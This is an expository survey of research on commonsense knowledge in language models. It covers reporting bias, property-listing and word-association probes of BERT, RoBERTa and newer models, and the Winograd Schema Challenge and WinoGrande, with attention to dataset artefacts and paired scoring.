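| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was over 600 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often. A system that estimated the risks from how often the text mentioned each kind of crash would get them badly wrong.

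Writers leave out the obvious and dwell on what is interesting. They will mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Gordon and Van Durme give the fact that walking involves moving one's legs as an example of knowledge that people hardly ever state, which is why "legs" has a low score in the invented table.

Text does imply some of what it leaves unstated. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs for extracting facts from text should look for such sentences. A language model trained to predict every word automatically gets some practice at inferring these facts, since predicting "break" after "but it didn't" is easier for a model that has learned what usually happens to dropped glasses.

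Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, tested whether models had recovered this kind of unstated knowledge. In one of their 18 scenarios, Erik has been wading barefoot and dries his feet with a towel, his shirt or his glasses. The towel is a usual choice and would work, the shirt is unusual but would work, and the glasses wouldn't work. An older measure of word similarity had rated the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the scenario, so a preference for the shirt should reflect something more than simple association.

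People rated the shirt as more sensible than the glasses. BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between the two, although RoBERTa gave the towel a higher probability than the shirt, so it had picked up the usual association but not what was physically possible. GPT-3 gave workable objects a higher probability than unworkable ones, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect of workability on people's ratings. The test had only eighteen scenarios. Still, GPT-3, which was far larger than the other two models and trained on far more text, had evidently learned some of what people leave unsaid. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the one-third figure shouldn't be taken as a limit on current models.

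Finally, a link may hold only in one dataset. Suppose the writer of a set of questions about Ana often used "slippers" as a wrong answer. A model fine-tuned on these questions could learn to avoid "slippers", which would raise its score on this test but be useless or harmful elsewhere. A model that wasn't fine-tuned on them can't have learned this pattern unless the questions were in its pretraining data. But it may still score higher if the right answers sound more natural than the wrong ones.

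One way to look for dataset-specific links is to reword the items while keeping their meaning. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) does this for every item in the WinoGrande validation set. If a model's correct answers depend on commonsense knowledge, paraphrasing should have little effect on its accuracy. A large drop suggests that the original wording contributed to those answers.

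### Would people meet the stricter standard?

On the knowledge view, reasoning requires applying rules to new cases. We should ask how much human common sense would meet this standard before we apply it to models.

Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, argued that people have two systems of reasoning. The associative system uses similarity and what has occurred close together in time. The rule-based system uses symbols with logical content, including variables that can stand for any object. Both can work on the same problem and reach different answers, and the rule-based system can suppress the associative answer, but not completely. On this account, going from walking to shoes is typical of associative processing, which Sloman does call reasoning.

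One of Sloman's main examples is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Between 80% and 90% of people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. Many people accept this once someone explains it but still feel inclined towards their original answer. Sloman took such contradictory beliefs as evidence of two systems.

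Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that Sloman's evidence has other explanations. Perhaps 30% to 40% of people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, since the other option says she is, and on that reading their answer is reasonable. They also argued that Sloman's distinction combines several distinctions that don't match. Some systems of probabilistic reasoning weigh many soft constraints at once, which sounds associative, but they do so by explicitly following the rules of probability. Sloman accepted that any apparently associative process can be described as following rules.

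That objection also applies to language models. One could call a model's preference for "shoes" a rule, or call a rule it follows a very complicated association, but neither description would show whether the model is reasoning. Gigerenzer and Regier suggested a narrower definition: an inference is associative if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. This at least allows a test. Closeness in time can explain why Ana's walk suggests shoes, but it can't easily explain the answer "bare feet" when she is walking to feel the sand between her toes.

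People don't always apply general rules consistently, even when they have time to think. In two experiments, the psychologist James Hampton found that people accept general statements about categories despite knowing of counterexamples. Someone might agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but deny that car seats are furniture. These three judgments would be inconsistent if the person treated "chairs are furniture" as a strict rule.

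A standard that required every commonsense answer to come from a rule would exclude much of human common sense. A fairer standard is whether the reasoner can set an association aside when the situation calls for it. People often can, though imperfectly, and a model should have to do so about as reliably as people answering the same questions.

### What each view predicts

The reasoning and knowledge views partly disagree about how to use the word "reasoning", and no experiment can settle that. But they also lead to different predictions about how a model will behave when a tester changes the question.

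| Change | Reasoning view | Knowledge view | Artefact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the question and keep the options | Score falls to about chance | Score falls to about chance | Score stays well above chance |
| Change one word so that the right answer reverses | The answer changes with the situation | The answer changes in familiar situations but often not in new ones | The answer usually stays the same |
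| Make the usual association wrong | The model slips about as often as people do | The model gives the usual answer even if it has the facts to reject it | Success depends on the wording and the options |

If a tester deletes Ana's walk and leaves only the options "shoes" and "slippers", a model that relies on the link with walking can only guess. A score well above chance would mean that the answer could be predicted from the options alone. This control can expose an artefact, but it can't separate knowledge from reasoning, since both depend on the question.

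A reversal test pairs "Before her walk, Ana changed into her ___" with "After her walk, Ana changed into her ___". The answer should change from "shoes" to "slippers". A model that reacts only to "walk" will choose "shoes" both times and get half of the items right, so a tester should use paired scoring, which gives credit only when both answers are right. Even a correct pair is weak evidence of reasoning here, because many people have written about changing into slippers when they get home. The knowledge view predicts failure mainly for reversed situations that people seldom describe.

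In the walk on the sand, the usual association is wrong. To test the knowledge view properly, the tester should separately ask whether shoes would keep the sand off Ana's feet. If a model answers yes but still recommends shoes, it has the fact and has failed to use it. If it answers no, its mistake shows only that it lacks the fact. If a model reliably gets such questions right in situations unlike any in its training data, the knowledge view is wrong about that model. Testers also need to ask people the same questions, because the reasoning view allows for some mistakes and only human results can show how many.

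## Stereotypic assumptions: naming a bear from its properties

Both sides of the disagreement about reasoning assume that language models have learned the associations people share. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) tested this by giving BERT and RoBERTa lists of properties and checking whether the models could name the thing described. They did not fine-tune the models, so any correct answers came from pretraining.

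### Assumptions that people leave unsaid

If Alice tells Bob that she has to walk her dog, she doesn't add that dogs need walking. In 1978 the linguist Ellen Prince named beliefs of this kind stereotypic tacit assumptions. They are about kinds of things, such as that people have dogs or that bears have claws, whereas a tacit assumption is about a particular individual, such as that Alice has a dog. Most people hold stereotypic tacit assumptions, and speakers rely on their listeners to supply them. The assumptions can have exceptions (people normally assume that countries have presidents, but Britain has none), and they need not concern social groups.

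Prince gave only a few examples, so Weir and colleagues turned to lists that psychologists had compiled. In 2005, Ken McRae and colleagues had people write down the properties of everyday things. A larger collection from 2014, the CSLB norms, covers 638 concepts with about 34 properties each. It also records each property's production frequency, the number of people who gave it. For example, 27 people wrote that a bear has fur and 15 that it has claws.

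A property that many people give independently is a good candidate for a shared assumption. But the lists overrepresent properties that distinguish one thing from another. People write that a cow goes "moo" but seldom that it has a heart, though they assume both. Researchers still use the older lists. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) used them to check a measure of bias about social groups.

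### From properties to a name

Weir and colleagues chose 266 concepts from the CSLB norms. They left out any whose name begins with a vowel sound, because the "a" before the blank would have counted against it. Each concept got ten prompts. The first gave the property that most people had listed, and each later prompt added the next most common one, which made 2,660 prompts in all. For the bear, the first prompt was "A ___ has fur." These are some of RoBERTa-large's answers as the list grew:

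| Properties in the prompt | Highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| fur | dog, cat, fox |
| fur, large size and claws | cat, bear, lion |
| those three, plus having teeth, being an animal, eating, being brown and living in woods | bear, wolf, cat |

For each prompt, the model ranked about 21,000 words by how probable they were in the blank. Weir and colleagues scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the right word for prompt *i*, then over *N* prompts:

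$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct word scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. "Bear" therefore scores 0.5 on the middle prompt in the table and 1 on the last. Ranking the words at random would give an MRR of about 0.0005.

With one property, RoBERTa-large scored 0.23. With ten, the four models tested (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa) scored between about 0.5 and 0.85, with RoBERTa-large the highest. Most of the improvement came from the first four or five properties. RoBERTa-large did better with four properties than any other model did with ten.

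An MRR above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the right word came first in most cases, although Weir and colleagues state that it does. A model that put the right word first 40% of the time and second the other 60% would score 0.70. In general, if the MRR is *m*, the share of prompts with the right word in first place lies between 2*m* − 1 and *m*. That share is between 70% and 85% for RoBERTa-large with ten properties, and between 0% and 50% for a model scoring 0.5. Even so, all four models scored far higher than they could have without learning a good deal about what people associate with bears, buses and cakes.

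Properties that many people had listed helped the models more than properties that few had listed. RoBERTa-large did about equally well with facts about what a thing does (bears eat fish) and general facts about it (bears live in forests), but worse with visual properties such as having fur. Weir and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models trained only on text lack knowledge of how things look. The visual clues may also have been less informative. The average visual property in the norms belongs to about six concepts, and the average non-visual one to about three, so even a person would find it harder to guess the animal from its fur.

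Later work suggests that the weakness with the senses is at least partly real. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that large language models have trouble judging how strongly people experience a word's meaning through particular senses or movements. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning on human ratings substantially improved these judgements.

### Adding up clues

RoBERTa-large evidently used several properties together, since "bear" rose in the ranking as the list grew. But a much simpler program could do the same. Suppose it stored only how common each word *c* is and how strongly each property goes with it, and then added these up for a list of *k* properties:

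$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \log P(c) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(\mathrm{property}_j \mid c)$$

Given only fur, this program would answer "dog", because dogs are common in text. It would switch to "bear" once the list included living in woods. It would have no general rule about bears and could do nothing further with the answer. The test therefore shows that the models learned the associations, but not whether they use them to infer anything beyond the name.

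Some of the mistakes seem to come more from word association than from missing knowledge. RoBERTa-large correctly named the tiger from its stripes alone, but when given ten properties, including "is a cat", "is a big cat" and "is endangered", it ranked "cat" first. Pet cats aren't endangered, and nobody describes a cat by saying that it is a cat, so the word's presence in the prompt probably influenced the model more than its meaning did. RoBERTa-large also answered "plane" for a flying machine with rotors and blades, which BERT-large correctly called a helicopter. Other mistakes were reasonable, such as those for the buffalo, whose ten listed properties describe a cow just as well.

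A newer model has done better on a related task. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, short definitions of everyday objects and asked for the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The model gave exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time after one solved example and 89.5% after 24. These figures aren't comparable with the MRR scores, because a definition is written to identify one thing and may well resemble dictionary entries in the training text.

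Two of Xu and colleagues' checks give evidence about how the model found the word. Scrambling the word order of the definitions affected its answers, which wouldn't happen if it only added up associations with the separate words. They also planted a false example that paired the definition being tested with an arbitrary symbol. When this was the only example, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct examples about other objects, it increasingly gave the proper word instead. So LLaMA3-70B was working from the meaning of the whole description to some extent, but the task only asks for a name. A test of inference would have to ask a further question, such as whether the animal in the woods could get into a zipped tent.

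### From a name to its properties

Weir and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the models the name and asking for the properties. They used the prompt "Everyone knows that a bear has ___" and compared the answers with the human lists.

| People's answers | Number who gave it | RoBERTa-large's answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 27 | teeth | 0.36 |
| claws | 15 | claws | 0.18 |
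| teeth | 11 | eyes | 0.05 |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 0.03 |
| paws | 7 | horns | 0.02 |

People and the model both listed claws and teeth. Only horns is wrong among the model's top five answers, but fur, the most common human answer, is missing. The model also listed eyes and ears, which people don't mention because nearly every other animal has them too. The tasks also differed, since psychologists had asked people for the properties of a bear, whereas the model was only continuing a sentence.

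The scores depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. Weir and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which reaches 1 if every property that people gave ranks above every other word. RoBERTa-large scored 0.50 on what things are made of and 0.32 on prompts ending in "has". Without the words "Everyone knows that", its score on the "has" prompts fell by nearly 0.3, to almost zero, probably because "has" can also introduce a past event. For example, BERT-large's first answer for what a motorcycle has was "crashed". A model can therefore fail such a prompt even if it has learned that motorcycles have wheels.

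A model can also pass by luck. Both BERT models answered that nearly everything was made of wood, including socks in the smaller model's case, so their correct answer for a ladder doesn't show that they had learned what ladders are made of.

Researchers can now ask models to list a concept's properties, as psychologists ask people to do, but the models' lists still differ from people's, at least for abstract ideas. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer properties related to feelings and inner states.

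Chlapanis and colleagues then measured how closely the kinds of property that models mentioned for a word, such as feelings, matched those that people mentioned. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Because the measure compares only kinds of property, a low correlation doesn't mean that the models' answers were false. When the researchers asked for ratings of how strongly a word involves aspects such as the senses or emotion, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. The models could report these aspects of meaning when asked about them but seldom mentioned them otherwise. Similarly, RoBERTa-large could use fur to identify a bear without listing fur as one of its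 properties.

### Human word associations

People produce property lists by describing a thing, but in a word-association test they give whatever comes to mind when they see a word, called the cue. Responses collected from many people are called word-association norms. The largest set in English, Small World of Words, has about 12,000 cues and is the one Liu and colleagues compared with ConceptNet.

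Liu and colleagues found that people's associations were closer to ordinary life than ConceptNet was. About 24% of the ideas in ConceptNet never appeared in a very large collection of text from books, compared with 1.5% of those in the association norms. Among the 71,000 ideas that both resources contain, the norms had 1.5 million links and ConceptNet had 691,000. They also took 3,487 short accounts of everyday situations, such as growing vegetables, and counted the links between the things and actions that went together in each. On average, there were fewer links between them in the norms than in ConceptNet.

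ConceptNet labels its links, while the norms record only that one word made people think of another. This difference should matter if associations are knowledge without reasoning. Yet when Liu and colleagues supplied a question-answering system with ConceptNet, it did better after they merged the seventeen kinds of label into seven, or even into one. Perhaps the labels were too unreliable to help, or the system couldn't use them. Or perhaps knowing that two things go together was usually enough to answer the questions, without knowing how.

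Most measures of similarity between words in a model are the same in both directions, so they miss the lopsidedness of human associations. People say that North Korea is more closely associated with China than China is with North Korea. Yao, Renwick and Barbosa (2022), in *WordTies*, devised a measure that allows for this. They fixed a cue word somewhere in an otherwise blank sentence and had the model repeatedly fill in and replace the other words until a sentence formed. After at least 3,000 such sentences per cue, they counted how many contained each other word. The association from *x* to *y* is the share of sentences with *x* that also contain *y*:

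$$\mathrm{score}(x \to y) = P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)}$$

The score in the other direction has the same numerator but is divided by *P*(*y*), so:

$$\frac{\mathrm{score}(x \to y)}{\mathrm{score}(y \to x)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The stronger association therefore runs from the rarer word to the more common one, here from North Korea to China. Where BERT and people both linked a pair of words, BERT had the direction right 98.5% of the time. However, under the formula, getting the direction right only requires identifying which word is more common.

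Human associations also don't chain like the steps of an argument. In an example from Yao and colleagues, "iPhone" brings "apple" to mind and "apple" brings "sour" to mind, but "iPhone" doesn't bring "sour" to mind. The two links depend on different senses of "apple".

For 37% of cues, BERT's strongest association matched one that people had given. When Yao and colleagues applied the same count directly to BERT's training text, the figure was 54%. BERT had picked up human-like associations from that text, but the text contained more of them than this method could extract from the model. RoBERTa's figure was 26%, although it had beaten the BERT model of the same size at naming things from their properties. Yao and colleagues noticed more web and email addresses among RoBERTa's sentences. How human a model's associations look depends on how the tester asks for them.

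### Newer models and the variety of human answers

Researchers can ask a chat model for the first word that comes to mind when it is given a cue word. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, did this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B for 12,281 cue words, running over a million trials with each model. They linked each model's responses into a network and used it to estimate how closely related pairs of words were. GPT-4o's network predicted people's similarity ratings about as well as a network built from human associations did. But only 54 of GPT-4o's 100 most frequent responses were also among people's top 100, and both models gave much less varied answers than people.

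Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) examined this lack of variety in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. They asked three smaller open models for associations to 490 cues, a hundred times each, and compared the answers with those of a hundred people.

| | Different first answers per cue | Share answering "sand" to "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 49% |
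| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 | 100% |

Qwen, the largest of the three, usually repeated one answer that was common among people. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single typical person. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, hardly changed Qwen's answers. It made Mistral's answers nearly as varied as people's, but many of the extra ones were answers that few or no people had given.

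*The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) likewise reports only a moderate overlap between models' and people's associations for emotional words. The models were more predictable and tended to exaggerate the emotion in the cue. This predictability doesn't lower scores on most commonsense tests, which reward the answer most people would give. But anyone who used Qwen as a substitute for a hundred people would conclude that they all associate "beach" with sand, when more than half of them thought of something else.

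## Winograd schemas: a test designed to exclude word association

A model could pass many commonsense tests just by learning which words people associate with each other. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to defeat word association. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [large/small]." The task is to decide what "it" refers to, which is the trophy when the last word is "large" and the suitcase when the last word is "small."

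Grammar allows either answer. Trophies and suitcases both come in large and small sizes, so neither "large" nor "small" is associated much more with one than the other. To get both versions right, a reader seems to need to know that an object won't fit into a container smaller than itself. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a similar pair of sentences in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, advocated it.

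### Levesque's conditions

Levesque set out most of the conditions for a Winograd schema in a 2011 paper. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words, known as the special words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different thing in each sentence.
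4. The basic meanings of the words don't rule out either answer. A sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. Simple counts of which words occur together don't give the answer. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them so easily that they may not notice the ambiguity.

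The fifth condition excludes items that can be solved by word association. Levesque and his co-authors called items that meet this condition "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of text wouldn't help much in solving them.

The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks which of the two candidates the pronoun refers to. This also protects against other shortcuts. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun is right about only one sentence in each pair, so its expected score is 50%.

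Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection, at about three an hour. He had to abandon one about books full of mistakes, some of which were "foolish" or "worthless", because people talk about foolish mistakes far more often than foolish books. The version of the test most researchers use has only 273 sentences.

### Choosing the more probable sentence

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems were tested in a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions drawn from books and other published text. The best scored 58%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few questions. Most entrants had programmed their systems with the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and that knowledge did not help with new ones.

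Language models soon did better with a much simpler method. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. In the trophy example, this means comparing a sentence that ends "because the trophy is too big" with one that ends "because the suitcase is too big".

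They tried two ways of scoring. If a candidate *c* replaces the pronoun at position *k* in a sentence of *n* words, the scores are:

$$\mathrm{Full}(c) = P(w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c, w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

$$\mathrm{Partial}(c) = P(w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c)$$

The full score is the probability of the whole sentence. The partial score is the probability of only the words after the candidate, given everything up to that point. The words before the pronoun are the same for both candidates, so the two scores can disagree only because the model expects one candidate more than the other in that position. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

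| Candidate | Probability of the candidate after "because" | Probability of "is too big" after the candidate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| the suitcase | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.00012 |

Full scoring picks the suitcase because the model gave "the suitcase" a high probability of coming next. Partial scoring leaves out that probability and picks the trophy. One of Trinh and Le's models scored 53.8% on the 273 sentences with full scoring and 56.4% with partial scoring.

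Trinh and Le's best system combined fourteen models and scored 63.7%. They had trained four of the models on nearly a million web documents selected for their overlap in wording with the test questions. This tailored the training to the test, although the selection didn't use the answers.

Trinh and Le also checked which words had most influenced the choice. In 97 of the 133 questions they examined this way, the special word was among the top two, and they took this to indicate "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". But word association would produce the same result, because a model that had learned only that racecars go with "fast" would also base its choice on the word "fast".

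### Items that association can solve

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) checked whether the 273 sentences met the fifth condition in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. They found that 37, or 13.5%, were associative, meaning one candidate clearly went better with the rest of the sentence. In one, Sam has broken both ankles and is walking with crutches, and "a month or so from now they should be unnecessary". "Unnecessary" goes more readily with crutches than with ankles.

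Trinh and Le's fourteen models together scored 83.8% on the associative sentences and 60.6% on the others. The larger of the two GPT-2 models tested scored 91.9% and 65.7%. Association evidently helped a great deal, but it doesn't explain all of the models' success, since guessing would be unlikely to score as high as 60.6% on the 236 non-associative sentences.

Trichelair and colleagues then swapped the candidates in the 131 sentences where this made sense. If Emma didn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", swapping the names should swap the answer. The fourteen models changed their answer only 44% of the time, and their accuracy on these sentences fell from 63.4% to 53.4%. GPT-2 changed its answer 63% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. In many cases, then, the models' answers depended more on the candidates themselves than on how the sentence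 described them.

### How WinoGrande was built and filtered

Scores on the original challenge rose quickly in 2019. In May, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT on other pronoun questions. In November, *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1%. People score between about 92% and 97%, depending on the study.

RoBERTa reached the 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a new collection of about 44,000 questions with a blank in place of the pronoun. Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande because they suspected that models were solving the existing questions for the wrong reasons.

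Crowdworkers wrote the questions in pairs. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which stopped the workers from returning to the same few topics. Three other workers then checked each question. It was kept only if most of them answered correctly, they agreed that one option was clearly better, and the words around the blank didn't give away the answer on their own. About 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

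Sakaguchi and colleagues next ran a filtering program called AfLite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. Every question received a score:

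$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

AfLite removed the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as their scores were at least 0.75, and then repeated the process with new classifiers. It stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold, which left 12,282 questions.

In one pair that AfLite flagged, William can only climb beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak (or strong). The unflattering word describes the climber who does worse, and the flattering word describes the one who does better. This kind of pattern can appear in thousands of questions even if no particular pair of words occurs together unusually often. When Sakaguchi and colleagues tried filtering by PMI instead, most of the pattern remained.

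It is debatable whether AfLite should have removed the climbing question. Someone who answers it from knowing that weak climbers stick to easy walls is using common sense. AfLite removes questions that the classifiers answer easily, and it can't distinguish accidental patterns in the wording from facts about the world.

On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. A version of RoBERTa given only the words around the blank scored 50.0%, so the filtering had removed that shortcut. RoBERTa reached 79.1% after fine-tuning on nearly 41,000 questions, including those AfLite had rejected. When fine-tuned on only the 9,248 filtered questions, it scored at chance. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that their model's 90.1% on the original challenge might partly reflect flaws in that test.

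WinoGrande also has flaws. AfLite often removed one question from a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without the twin, clues unrelated to the special word can again help a model find the answer. Kocijan and colleagues also found questions that association can solve, such as whether a person with bipolar disorder or one with anxiety had "terrible nerves". In another question, square tablecloths won't cover round tables because something was square, so the sentence contains the answer.

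### Scoring both sentences together

Elazar and colleagues objected to the way researchers scored the challenge as well as to the questions. Levesque had paired the sentences to defeat shortcuts, but researchers were giving credit for each sentence separately. They proposed group scoring, a form of paired scoring in which each pair earns the lower of its two scores:

$$\mathrm{groupScore}(x) = \min_j f(x_j)$$

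Here *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is 1 if the model gets sentence *j* right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets both sentences right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single sentence.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on the complete sentences and on two damaged versions. One version deleted both candidates from the text, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, although neither version gives a person enough to go on. All figures are percentages:

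| Text shown to the model | Original challenge, single sentences | Original challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.71 | 79.41 | 71.49 | 58.45 |
| Both candidates deleted | 60.72 | 40.35 | 53.07 | 31.05 |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.88 | 33.88 | 53.11 | 22.34 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The fall from 89.71% to 79.41% isn't in itself evidence of shortcuts, because a model that got each sentence right 89.71% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get both right about 80.5% of the time. The errors themselves are more informative. RoBERTa got one sentence right in each of the 28 pairs it failed, which means that it chose the same candidate for both sentences even though the special word had changed.

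The results on the damaged sentences are stronger evidence of artefacts. With both candidates deleted, the model still got 40.35% of the pairs in the original challenge right, more than 15 points above chance. Removing the associative sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had identified lowered this only to 34.41%, so people hadn't spotted all the clues. But the size of the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. When Elazar and colleagues used a different method, the score on complete pairs hardly changed, but the score with the candidates deleted fell from 40.35% to 29.82%.

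Some of the success may come from memory. The model solved the trophy pair in both damaged versions, although there is no obvious association to exploit. The sentence is famous, and Elazar and colleagues found it on two web pages in a collection that RoBERTa probably trained on.

The comparison also supports the complaint about missing twins. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all the WinoGrande development questions but 71.49% on those that still had a twin, so the questions without a twin were easier.

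### What the models knew before fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues argued that a model should get its common sense from pretraining, because no set of training questions could cover enough facts. For example, in one sentence from the original challenge, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A model might solve this after learning that steel is hard from a WinoGrande training question about whether "a steel property" or a wooden one was harder. But it would learn nothing from that question about styrofoam, which replaces steel in the other version of the sentence.

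They therefore tested models without fine-tuning. They put the correct candidate in place of the pronoun and hid the special word, so that the model had to choose between "large" and "small" in "because the trophy is too ___". In the twin sentence, "the suitcase" replaced "the trophy". These are the results for the largest version of each model, including ALBERT, a relative of BERT:

| Model | Original challenge, single sentences | Original challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, pairs |
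|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.41 | 23.91 | 55.56 | 12.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.91 | 47.83 | 54.86 | 12.50 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.80 | 57.61 | 58.68 | 20.83 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

No model scored above 20.83% on the WinoGrande pairs. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed at chance level and that most of the progress on Winograd schemas had come from fine-tuning.

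A model can do worse than guessing on pairs if it gives the same answer to both sentences, as with these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | large | small |
|---|---|---|
| ... because the trophy is too ___ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ... because the suitcase is too ___ | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The model chooses "large" both times, so it gets one sentence right and earns nothing for the pair.

The published scores show how often this happened. Let *a* be the share of single sentences a model gets right, *g* the share of pairs with both right, and *h* the share with exactly one right. Each pair of the last kind contributes half its sentences to *a*, so:

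$$a = g + \frac{h}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 2(a - g)$$

For BERT-large on WinoGrande, *h* is 2 × (55.56 − 12.50), so the model chose the same word for both sentences in about 86% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that the models were answering at random. A model with no relevant knowledge would get both sentences in a pair wrong about as often as it got both right. BERT-large got both right in 12.5% of pairs and both wrong in only about 1.4%, and for ALBERT-xxlarge the figures are 20.8% and 3.5%. So when these models changed their answer between the two sentences, they usually changed it correctly. They had learned something relevant, though it seldom determined their choice. In the invented example, too, the model rates "small" as relatively more likely for the suitcase than for the trophy, but not by enough to overcome its general preference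 for "large".

Results on the original challenge are also hard to explain by guessing. ALBERT-xxlarge got 57.61% of those pairs right, and 54.79% when the associative ones were excluded. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because they had found fewer artefacts in it. They acknowledged, however, that its sentences can be unnatural, like the one about the steel property, and a model trained on ordinary text may handle them badly for that reason.

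Finally, Elazar and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning helped. ALBERT's score on pairs rose from 17% with no training questions to 53% with 2,000, but the next 14,000 questions added only 11 points. They saw the slow later gains as a sign that training on more questions is a poor way to acquire common sense. The rapid early rise suggests that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and needed training to use it for the task, a possibility they also considered.

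### The authors' verdict on the challenge

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote with Kocijan and others, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Because people seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, Davis and Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, had assumed that a machine would need it too. Language models had learned to do the task, yet Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that these models could reason with common sense consistently.

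They also doubted whether anyone could enforce the ban on association. The condition rules out "simple frequency of co-occurrence" without specifying which texts to count in. Search engine counts are unreliable because they vary between users and over time. It is also unclear what counts as simple. In one schema, Joe has sold his house and bought another, and will be "moving out of it on Thursday". No single word shows that "it" is the old house, but a Google search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for the phrase about moving out of his old house and two for the equivalent phrase with "new". Language models learn far more complex patterns than this. Levesque's condition excludes the crudest word counts, but there is no obvious point at which a more complex statistical pattern stops being association.

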